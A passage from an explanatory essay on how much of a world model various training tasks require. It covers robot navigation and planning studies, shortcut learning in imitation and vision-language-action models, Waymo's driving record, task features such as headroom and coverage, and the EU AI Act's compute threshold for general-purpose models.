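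A model therefore didn't need general text to learn to write small, clearly specified functions. But the Python files were full of comments, names and messages in English, so even Codex trained from scratch would have learned some facts about the things people write programs for. Jin and Rinard's network was trained on texts that contained only grids and operations, so it could not have learned about anything else.

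## Do robots and self-driving cars need a model of the world to act well?

Unlike a network that reads only a list of moves, a robot can look at its surroundings again after every action, so it may not have to remember or predict much. In 1991 Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, summed this up as "the world is its own best model". Engineers had earlier tried to make robots that built a complete internal model and planned with it. One of these robots, Shakey, could find its way between rooms and push blocks around, but its makers had to keep the rooms bare, light them carefully and paint the blocks so that their edges stood out. Brooks's robots had no central model. Simple behaviours, such as wandering or stopping short of an obstacle, responded directly to sensor readings, which also determined which behaviour took control.

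In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) worked out where this approach should succeed. In a jigsaw puzzle, whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. A creature can act this way if it can perceive enough cues from where it is and can undo any bad effects of the actions those cues suggest. Making tea only partly qualifies. People can pour and stir by watching what they do, but they can't put out the right number of cups without knowing how many guests are coming. Kirsh also expected trouble with tasks that involve predicting other people, avoiding dangers that are out of sight, or following advice.

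Feedback also has to be quick. Suppose a robot arm picks parts off a belt that moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to turn a camera image into a movement. If the arm reaches for where it last saw a part, it will miss by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 metres. It has to predict where the part will be, but knowing the belt's speed is enough for that.

### Copying people or earning reward

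Developers usually train robots with one of two objectives. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task and the network learns to predict what they did, much as the Othello program learns to predict moves. In reinforcement learning, the network learns to maximize its total reward over the whole task. A "model-free" reinforcement learning system learns which actions earn more reward without being trained to predict the situations those actions will lead to.

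Neither objective contains a term for predicting the next state. Zhu notes that a policy can be learned without explicitly modeling the world, although acting well often means implicitly capturing relevant parts of the environment. Most robots train on far fewer goals than the theorem on multi-step goals assumes, so the theorem doesn't settle when this happens, and the evidence has to come from trained systems.

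The two objectives also depend on different situations. An imitator's loss depends on the situations the demonstrator got into, while the reward depends on those the system's own actions produce.

### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained a simulated agent to navigate 3D scans of real houses without a camera or a sense of touch. The agent, a cylinder 1.5 metres tall, received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and nothing in its network's design favoured maps.

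The agent reached its goal 95.1% of the time in unfamiliar houses, mostly by following walls. Its efficiency score, which compares its route with the shortest one, was 62.9%. A handwritten wall-following program scored 46% on efficiency, even though the researchers told it at each wall whether left or right was better. The trained agent relied heavily on memory. It almost never reached the goal when it could use only its current observation, and its performance kept improving until its memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

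Wijmans and colleagues then trained a second blind agent to use the first agent's memory. Starting with the memory from a completed trip, the second agent made the same trip with 85.0% efficiency, taking shortcuts where the first had wandered. A similar agent that started with an empty memory scored 13 points lower but still beat the first agent, so the memory accounted for only part of the gain. The memory helped just as much on the return trip, which suggests that it contained something more like a map than a list of turns.

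The map was rough. When another network predicted the floor plan from the agent's memory, the area it got right was 32.5% of the combined area of the true and predicted plans. The figure was 12.5% for an untrained agent moved along the same route. The memory also held less information about detours that hadn't helped the agent reach its goal.

Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, even though these agents had strictly more information. They suspect that seeing the obstacles made an easier solution available. An agent trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. The goal in both cases was still to reach a point, so whether a map appeared depended on the agent's senses and the variety of houses, as Brooks's argument would suggest.

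### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is visible, but Sokoban doesn't meet Kirsh's condition about irreversible effects.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban from reward alone, over 250 million steps. For each square of the board, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either happened. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's internal activity than when given the board. The predicted directions usually formed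 routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and the first step of the long route as part of the agent's plan. The agent took the long route and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of similar size produced this result 28% to 34% of the time. Rerouting a box worked less often, 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

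The plans also improved when the network had more time to compute. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the probes predicted its later moves better. Training checkpoints show that extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the point when its plans became readable.

This is good evidence that reward alone can teach a network to predict the results of its actions several steps ahead. But the plans represent only what the agent expects to do, which is much less than the full transition function. The network's memory also had the same grid layout as the board, which probably made the plans easier to learn. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

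### Learning the wrong cause

An imitator can match good actions without learning what makes them good. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will predict the driver's actions very well. When the network drives, it will fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

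Even without such a light, a network can copy the previous action. Suppose the training data has ten frames per second and the driver starts or stops braking once every five seconds. Repeating the previous action is then correct in 49 frames out of 50. But a car that follows this rule and sets off without braking will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this "copycat problem" as a widespread form of causal confusion.

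de Haan and colleagues draw attention to an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks had the same design, but only one received the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting new demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
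| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Giving the network more information improved its predictions but made it drive worse. Testing on new demonstrations couldn't reveal the problem, because the expert had produced those too.

de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they displayed the player's previous action on the screen in the game Pong. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* points out that in such tests the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. The Grand Theft Auto result is harder to dismiss, because a car's past positions are an ordinary thing to give a driver.

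Reinforcement learning would penalise the copycat as soon as it crashed. de Haan and colleagues used this idea to train a network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs, then let it act to find out which inputs it should ignore to earn the most reward. In another version, they asked the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed most. Both methods add information about cause and effect that the demonstrations lacked.

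### Robots that follow the camera angle

Many general-purpose robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually start from a network trained on images and text from the web and then train it on demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, a popular source of demonstrations, combines more than a million recordings from separate robot projects.

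In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three such models in simulation, instructing them to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data but came from different projects, and the models had apparently learned to recognise the project from the look of the scene and ignore the instruction.

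Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly the camera's viewpoint gives away the task. For two projects with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the projects, measured in bits. If each project has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1, so a model can ignore the instruction entirely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. Even then, the viewpoint still reveals which project a scene came from. To remove that clue, the projects have to overlap.

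They tested this on a real arm with π₀, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. After the swap, π₀ succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the wrong task. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. The added demonstrations made the viewpoint a poor predictor of what the robot should do, though they never showed either original task from its swapped viewpoint.

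More variety doesn't always help. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The experiments were small, but they show how a model could still learn a simple shortcut from a huge dataset.

### What probes find in these models

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, had learned the transition function. They trained probes to predict how the model's encoding of the camera image would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. In all four groups of simulated tasks, probes that read the model's internal layers predicted these changes better than probes that read only the encoded image. Molinari and colleagues conclude that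 OpenVLA contains a world model.

The probes could instead be detecting only the robot's intended action. A model that copies demonstrations has to compute its next movement, and knowing that the arm is about to move left is enough to roughly predict how the picture will change. A stronger test would check whether the model also represents what would happen if the robot did something else.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, formalise that question. Let x be the physical state, u a possible series of actions, F_u(x) the state those actions would lead to, and ψ a quantity of interest, such as an object's height. Their condition is

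ψ(F_u(x)) = λ(x) · γ(u),

where λ(x) is the model's internal activity and γ(u) is a probe that depends on the proposed actions. An ordinary probe for the object's present height is the special case in which nothing moves.

Jeong and colleagues prove that for a broad class of physical systems, some representation λ satisfies this condition as closely as one likes. The proof doesn't show that training on demonstrations produces such a representation. In tests on a version of OpenVLA, they report that these linear probes, and steering the robot by shifting its internal activity along a line, were competitive with much more flexible methods. This comes closer to evidence of a strong world model, although a model could represent a few useful quantities this way and little else.

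Some of the information that probes recover may also predate any robot training. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026), which uses probes for depth and object outlines, notes that the vision component of one VLA, π₀-FAST, began as a general image model and was then trained further on images and text. Probes have practical uses regardless of where the information came from. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses them as a lightweight way to monitor π₀'s successor, π₀.₅, while the robot works.

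### What helps in an unfamiliar home

Physical Intelligence introduced π₀.₅ in 2025 and tested it in homes outside its training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket. Only about 400 hours of its data showed mobile robots doing housework. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including stationary arms in other homes, robots in laboratories, and images and text from the web.

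The company retrained the model, leaving out one of these sources at a time. Without the data from the stationary arms or the laboratory robots, the model was clearly worse at the household jobs. Removing the web data made little difference to those jobs overall, but the model did worse when the instructions named kinds of objects that weren't in the robot data. The web data seems to have helped the model recognise objects, and the varied robot data seems to have taught it how to handle them. Performance also rose with the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

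Xing and colleagues credit π₀.₅'s developers with carefully holding some factors in their data fixed while varying others, and with largely avoiding the Open X-Embodiment dataset. Variety also mattered in a later experiment by Simar Kareer and colleagues (2025), in which videos of people doing a task helped a version of π₀.₅ only after it had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots.

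π₀.₅ learned to name the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, before producing movements, but it had no objective of predicting future images. A robot can therefore do useful work in a strange house without one. The blind agents fit this pattern too, since they coped with new houses only after training in many.

### Adding the future to the objective

Other developers do train robots to predict what they will see. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) describes models that generate pictures of the future to guide their movements, models that predict a compressed version of it, and "world action models", which tie the prediction of future images more closely to the robot's actions. Zhu relates these to ordinary policies through one joint probability. If h is the history so far, a the next action and o′ the next observation, then

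p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a).

Imitation trains only the policy, p(a | h), which predicts the next action a from the history h. The added objective also trains p(o′ | h, a), which predicts the observation o′ that follows the action. Predicting images gives the network much more to learn from, because an image contains far more numbers than a movement command. But successful demonstrations show the effects of good actions and seldom show what happens after a mistake, such as dropping a glass.

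Training robots to predict images as well as actions seems to help them act. Jun Cen and colleagues (2025) trained WorldVLA to predict both, and on simulated tasks it succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than the same network trained on actions alone. In *Fast-WAM* (2026), removing the prediction of future video from training lowered performance much more than skipping it only when the robot acted.

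Training robots to predict video probably helps mostly by teaching the network useful representations of objects and motion. If the benefit came mainly from predicting the outcome before each movement, skipping that step should have hurt performance more. Other policies can perform many of these tasks without the video-prediction objective.

### Driving

Driving is often proposed as an AI-complete problem because almost anything can turn up on a road, but staying on the road is a much simpler task. In a US military project of the 1980s, engineers first tried to reconstruct the road ahead in three dimensions, often with absurd results. Two teams then got vehicles to follow roads by finding the road in the camera image and steering to stay on it.

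Sensors can't show what people on city streets will do next, so developers explicitly train driving systems to predict what other road users will do. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, publishes a dataset for training models to predict eight seconds of future movement from one second of past movement. Here engineers made world modeling part of the training objective because they knew the task needed it.

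Waymo has given the public driverless rides since 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six US metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025. Over Waymo's first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the company estimates human drivers would have had in the same places. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, because the US average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles amounts to only 1.5 over that distance.

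Self-driving cars get a lot of their information about the road from maps and sensors. Waymo's maps record lanes, kerbs and traffic signals in advance, so the car mainly has to detect what has changed. Its newest vehicles have 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and don't use such detailed maps. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and started removing those employees from some cars in January 2026.

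People supply some of the broader knowledge that self-driving cars use. When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote worker, who might tell it which lane is open, but the car still does the driving. In early 2026 the company had about 70 such workers on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. On Shahaf and Amir's measure, which counts the work left to a human helper, driving is mostly but not completely automated.

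That arrangement works as long as few cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated dark lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and the power cut produced far more of these requests than usual. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked streets.

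In another failure, Waymo cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases in the autumn of 2025, several of them after a software update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo issued a recall that December. A stopped school bus is a familiar and visible sight, and the rule is simple, so the cause was probably not a lack of general knowledge. The car has to apply the rule reliably from every angle and in every kind of traffic, which requires accuracy and coverage.

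Driving on real roads is a slow way to collect examples of rare events. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a wide range of video. The simulator can generate camera and lidar data for scenes the cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It needs a broad world model to generate these scenes, but the driving system trained on them only has to learn to drive through them.

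## Which features of a task show, before training, how much of a world model it needs?

Before training, developers have only a description of the task, which covers what the network will receive, how it will be scored and where the examples will come from. This description can show how well a network could score without a world model, but not whether the network will learn one.

### Shortcuts and headroom

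*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the picture. Because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, this shortcut helped it predict pneumonia without using any information about the condition of the patients' lungs.

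A simple subtraction gives the headroom:

headroom = best possible score − score of the best shortcut.

Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 80% of patients have pneumonia and half from one where 10% do. A program that guesses from the hospital alone is right 85% of the time. If a perfect reading of the lungs would be right 95% of the time, the headroom is 10 percentage points. If all the scans instead come from a single hospital where half the patients have pneumonia, guessing from the hospital is right only half the time, and the headroom is 45 points. The disease and the scoring rule are the same in both cases, so the choice of data alone can change how much a program can gain from learning about lungs.

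Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies the same idea to probes. A probe's accuracy means little without a floor, which is how well a simple summary of the input predicts the same fact, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the list of moves determines the board. To estimate the floor, Garg trained simple predictors to guess the contents of each square from summaries that never involve flipping a disc. Always giving the most common answer was right 46% of the time. Knowing the move number and the square's position raised this to 62%, and adding information about the latest moves raised it to 66%. Adding who had placed a disc on each square, and how long ago, raised it to 80%. This last summary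 describes the board as it would be if no disc were ever flipped. A program can therefore guess about 80% of the squares correctly while ignoring the flips that make the game hard to follow, so tracking them can add at most about 20 percentage points.

A linear probe that labelled discs as black or white read Othello-GPT's board with 74% accuracy, which is below the floor set by ignoring the flips. A more flexible probe with the same labels scored 89%, closing 45% of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy. When Garg labelled the discs as the current player's or the opponent's, a linear probe scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap. The evidence that Othello-GPT tracks flips is therefore strong, but it comes mainly from probes that use the players' point of view. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies did, so the 45% and 92% figures are probably too low.

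These figures give the headroom for reading the board, not the headroom in the score Othello-GPT was trained on. In the made-up position with 14 candidate squares and 10 legal moves, the headroom in the training score is ln 14 − ln 10, or about 0.34. A researcher could find the real average without training a network by running the shortcut and a program that applies the rules on a few thousand games and comparing their losses.

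The same check supports part of the claim that language models contain a map. The spelling of place names alone explained 61% of the variation in location worldwide, since names contain hints of language and region. The probe on the largest Llama 2 model explained 91%, closing about three quarters of the gap between 61% and 100%. Within New York City, spelling explained 33%, because many names include a borough or a street number. The probes on the smallest and largest models explained 22% and 36%, which is no evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

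Headroom can disappear because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. The floor rises to the ceiling when the input more or less states the answer. Other researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a language model's internal activity, with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that word and letter counts alone predicted the same attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, because language models had written the conversations to reveal them.

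The best score a probe can achieve falls to the baseline when the input stops revealing the hidden fact. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several medical-style studies, which requires estimating how much the true effect varies between studies. When random error in the studies hid more of that variation, a probe's score for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best achievable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe's lower score does not by itself show that the network got worse. In both cases, the probe recovered about four fifths of the range between the baseline and the best achievable score.

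The floor is the weak point of the method, because nobody can list every shortcut. A rule that guessed roughly which discs had flipped would beat 80%. Better shortcuts raise the floor, so if the ceiling is right, an estimate of headroom can only fall as people think of them.

### Six features

A developer can look for six features in a task's description:

1. Hidden variables that affect the score. If the right answer depends on facts missing from the latest input, such as the colours of discs, the network has to work them out from earlier inputs. The inputs must also reveal those facts somehow, or no amount of training will help.
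2. Horizon. Over one step, a system can often act well by knowing only which action is best. Over many steps without correction, small mistakes about what each action does add up. A robot that looks again after every movement has a fairly short horizon in this sense, even if its job takes an hour.
3. Variety of goals. A single goal requires only the distinctions that affect that goal. Each new goal can make a distinction matter that the system could previously ignore.
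4. Coverage of the data. If the training data never include a situation in which a shortcut fails, training never penalises the shortcut.
5. Headroom over the best shortcut. Training follows the average loss, so a network is more likely to learn something that helps a lot on many examples than something that helps slightly on a few.
6. Reference to things outside the domain. A Go position can't mention contract law, but an email or a request for software can. Only then can the score depend on knowing about contract law.

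Hidden variables, horizon and coverage mainly affect fidelity, or how accurate the model has to be within its domain. Outside reference affects breadth. Variety of goals and headroom can affect either. For example, more varied goals call for a more accurate model of Othello if the tasks are Othello puzzles, but for broader knowledge of shops, trains and people if the tasks are errands.

For horizon and variety of goals, Nayebi has proved results that put numbers on the effect. Suppose an agent bets on how often an action will have a certain result in n tries, and its average regret is δ. Leaving out a small term, one version of the limit on the average error in the transition probabilities recovered from its bets is

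1.73/√n + 1.5δ.

With 5% regret, this is about 0.25 for 100 tries and 0.09 for 10,000. A longer horizon shrinks the part that depends on n but not the part that depends on regret, so it guarantees an accurate model only if the agent also has low regret.

The result for goals concerns an agent that can't see the whole state. If it only has to bet on whether rain is more likely than not, it will make the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Suppose it also has to choose between betting on rain and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. The point at which it switches from rain to the lottery reveals the probability it gives to rain. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probability is at most

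2δ + 1/(4K²).

With no regret and one lottery, this allows a typical error of 0.5, which is too large to be useful. Ten lotteries about the same event reduce it to 0.05.

### More training tasks

Theorems about good performance don't establish what training produces. Allan Raventós and colleagues directly tested one feature, the diversity of training tasks, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied a list of numbers by fixed weights and added up the products. A transformer received slightly noisy examples of one rule and had to predict the sum for a new list. The researchers varied the number of different rules in the training data but kept the total at 128 million sequences.

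When trained on up to about 64 rules, the network behaved as if it had memorised them all. It made the best possible predictions for those rules but could not solve tasks with new ones. With enough rules, it solved new tasks too. In the small networks studied, this change came at about 2,900 rules. Above that number, they learned much as they did with an unlimited supply of rules.

This result is surprising because, when the number of rules is finite, the best possible training score always comes from knowing exactly which rules are in the pool. The networks that could solve new tasks therefore fell short of that score, and they could not have solved new tasks if they had reached it. Adding rules probably made memorising so difficult that networks of limited size and training learned the general method instead, even though it was still not optimal.

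Several studies from 2026 fill in the details:

- *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows that tasks with more input numbers need a greater variety of training examples for similar performance on new ones. With a diversity of 10, performance on new examples got worse as training went on, and with 100 it improved steadily.
- *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the number of examples fixed. This narrowed the gap between familiar and new tasks, but one type of learner became less accurate on the familiar ones.
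- *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds more than one threshold between memorising and generalising. Networks can generalise for a while and then memorise some of their training tasks after all.

The number of training tasks can also be a misleading measure of their diversity. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon (2026) instead measures diversity by how little the tasks overlap mathematically. By this measure, a thousand rules that all depend on the same two numbers would be less diverse than ten rules that depend on different ones. Greater diversity of this kind made networks learn sooner, and it helps explain why they seem to cope with unfamiliar tasks.

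All of these are small mathematical tasks. A network that goes from memorising 64 rules to applying the general method has a better model of the same domain, but it still has no model of anything outside that domain.

### Random walks and optimal plans

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) varied the training data instead. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to solve planning puzzles. In one, Blocksworld, the model has to turn one arrangement of blocks into another by moving one block at a time, and it can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it.

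They compared three kinds of training plan. Optimal plans came from a conventional planning program. Random walks were short series of valid actions chosen at random, with the final arrangement treated as the goal. The remaining kind was a random walk that never returned to an earlier arrangement. The models trained on puzzles with three to five blocks:

| Training plans | Reached the goal, 3–5 blocks | Ranked all valid actions above all invalid ones, 3–5 blocks | Reached the goal, 6 blocks | Reached the goal, 8 blocks | Used only valid actions, 10 blocks |
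|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| Random walks without returns | 99% | 36% | 53% | 6% | 4% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 14% | 10% |

All three models solved familiar puzzles almost perfectly, but the one trained on optimal plans could seldom rank valid actions above invalid ones. An optimal plan shows one good action at each point, so training on such plans doesn't teach a model to rank valid but pointless actions above impossible ones. Human chess games have the same drawback when a model has to learn the rules from them.

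The model trained on plain random walks learned the rules best but never reached a goal with six or more blocks. Emami and colleagues suggest that the larger puzzles differed most from its training data. The plans in that data had at most five steps and often doubled back, so they included few examples of reaching distant states. Even with ten blocks, most of the plans the model produced broke no rules. Learning what each action does is therefore not enough to plan well, and a task that requires both knowledge of the rules and planning has to reward both.

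The study doesn't fully isolate coverage. Emami and colleagues gave each model the same number of plans, but drew the Blocksworld random walks from a set with 1,013 distinct goals and the optimal plans from one with 500. The comparison between the two kinds of random walk is better controlled, because both sets had 1,013 goals. It suggests that coverage includes at least the arrangements a walk reaches and the valid actions it shows in each one. Forbidding returns makes the walk reach more arrangements, but it also leaves out some of the valid actions in each, and the model learned to treat those actions as unlikely.

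Linear probes on the models' internal activity could distinguish valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly in every model, including the one trained on optimal plans. They were much less accurate at identifying which block was on top of which. A network trained on a narrow dataset may therefore have some knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

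If one candidate network in a hundred can solve a task, and one in a hundred can solve another, unrelated task, only about one in 10,000 can solve both. Enough demanding tasks might rule out every network that doesn't model the world. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2024) call a general form of this idea the contravariance principle, which says that harder tasks have fewer solutions and that those solutions are likely to be more alike. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that better language models organise their representations more like vision models do, though the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

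Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer that a network has to make real use of to reach a given loss. Suppose two networks solve the task, and a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's at that layer and the next. If the layer has d units, the share of units that match one to one is then at least

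m/d.

If the task needs 80 units, at least 80% of the units in a layer of 100 match, but the guarantee falls to 0.8% in a layer of 10,000. Another of their theorems shows that networks similar at the final layer are also similar at earlier ones, but it also assumes networks with few more units than the task needs. Developers usually train networks far larger than the minimum, so the theorems are least informative about the networks people use.

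Networks that do better at tasks such as recognising objects also tend to predict brain recordings better, and Yamins and Nayebi offer their results as an explanation for this pattern. The pattern is evidence of some convergence, although even untrained networks often predict such recordings better than chance.

Other work suggests that networks can behave similarly but differ greatly inside. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same picture, such as a skull. In networks that people had evolved by repeatedly choosing images they liked, changing one number could open the skull's mouth. In networks trained in the usual way to copy the picture, similar changes mostly distorted it. This may be consistent with the contravariance principle, because copying one picture is an easy task, which should have many solutions. But the language models that learned to track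 a series of swaps also used two different methods, one of which was partly a shortcut.

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size, even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours.

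A more basic objection is that convergence doesn't guarantee a world model. Two networks trained on the hospital scans might both learn to recognise the hospital. Nayebi proved that if two agents perform almost perfectly and remember nothing unnecessary, they must make the same distinctions in memory, but these are only the distinctions that the tests require. A difficult task therefore requires a world model only if shortcuts fail on it, which depends on headroom and coverage.

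### Six tasks compared

The table applies the features to six tasks. Most of the entries are judgements, since few people have measured headroom for real tasks.

| Task | Hidden variables | Horizon | Variety of goals | Coverage | Headroom | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Sender's intent | One decision | One | Good, except for new tricks | Small | Yes, but it rarely matters |
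| Predicting Othello moves | Colours of discs | One move, after up to 59 others | One | Very good with random games | Moderate | None |
| Six-hour weather forecasts | Few, since the map shows most of the state | One step | One score for many places and quantities | Good, except for extremes | Large | None |
| Household robots | Contents of cupboards, people's plans | Minutes, with frequent correction | Few or many, depending on the instructions | Poor | Large in new homes | Through instructions |
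| Software work | Program's state, user's wishes | Hours or days | Very many | Good for public code, poor for private needs | Depends on the tests | Yes |
| Text prediction | Facts, events and intentions behind the text | One word, with effects on later ones | Very many, within one score | Very good, but uneven | Small per word, spread over many subjects | Yes |

On this basis, Othello and weather forecasting should produce models with fairly high fidelity and no breadth. Text prediction should produce a very broad model whose accuracy varies with how often a subject comes up and how much it affects the next word. Software work should require both breadth and fidelity, but only as far as the tests check them. The prediction for household robots depends on their instructions. A robot that only puts plates in a sink needs to know about plates and sinks, while one that must follow any spoken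 request faces nearly the same range of subjects as a language model.

Spam filtering shows why no single feature is enough. An email can be about anything, so the task has as much outside reference as text prediction. But Paul Graham reported in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that a filter based only on how often words appeared in his good and bad mail missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages, with no false alarms. That left almost no headroom for improving the filter by making it understand the messages. A fraudster can defeat such a filter with a careful, personal email to one company's accountant. If the score gave those emails more weight, there would be much more headroom. The inputs would still be emails, but to score well the filter would need to know something about invoices, suppliers and how the boss usually writes.

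The effect of each feature therefore depends largely on the others, so they can't simply be added up. Outside reference makes breadth possible, but training does little to produce it unless the cases that need it appear in the data and strongly affect the score. Similarly, hidden variables lead to an accurate model only if there is headroom for tracking them.

### A fair test of the list

This list of features was made after the results it is meant to explain were known, so fitting them is not evidence that it works. It also has six features for six tasks, so a formula with an adjustable weight for each feature could fit almost any set of results.

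A fair test would use new tasks. Researchers could write 40 small worlds as computer programs, such as invented board games, delivery puzzles and simulated machines, so that the true state is always known. They could arrange these in 20 pairs, with the two tasks in each pair differing in one feature. For example, the move list in one version of a game might include the pieces each move captures, while in the other version the network has to infer them. Raters who see only the written descriptions would score each feature and publish a prediction of which task in each pair will produce the more accurate world model.

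Another team would then train the same kind of network on every task with the same amount of computation. To measure fidelity, the team would alter the network's internal state to see whether the outputs change correctly, and run out-of-distribution tests. Random guessing would get at least 15 of the 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time, so 15 would be a reasonable target to announce in advance. Measuring breadth would require separate pairs of tasks and tests of how quickly each network learns something from another domain.

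The list should also predict more accurately than simpler methods, such as guessing from the amount of training data. If two raters give the same task description very different scores for headroom, that feature is too vague to be useful, regardless of the networks' results.

### How European law draws the line

Lawmakers have had to separate general models from narrow ones using facts that are easy to check. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission decided in its July 2025 guidelines that it could not list the abilities this requires. Its rough test uses the amount of training computation and the type of output, both of which a company knows without running any evaluation.

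The threshold of 10²³ operations is typical of training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so such a model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but values it for combining model size and the amount of data in one number. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the threshold in July 2026.

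The type of output separates a chess model from a language model better than computation does, because developers can use any amount of computation for either. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output allows such a wide range of abilities. This reason is close to the point about outside reference. The Commission counts computer code as text. Models that make images or video from text also qualify, since they can produce many kinds of picture.

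The law also excludes models for chess, video games and weather because of their type of output, and their narrow range of tasks only confirms that result. This agrees with the table above, where neither Othello nor weather forecasting has outside reference.

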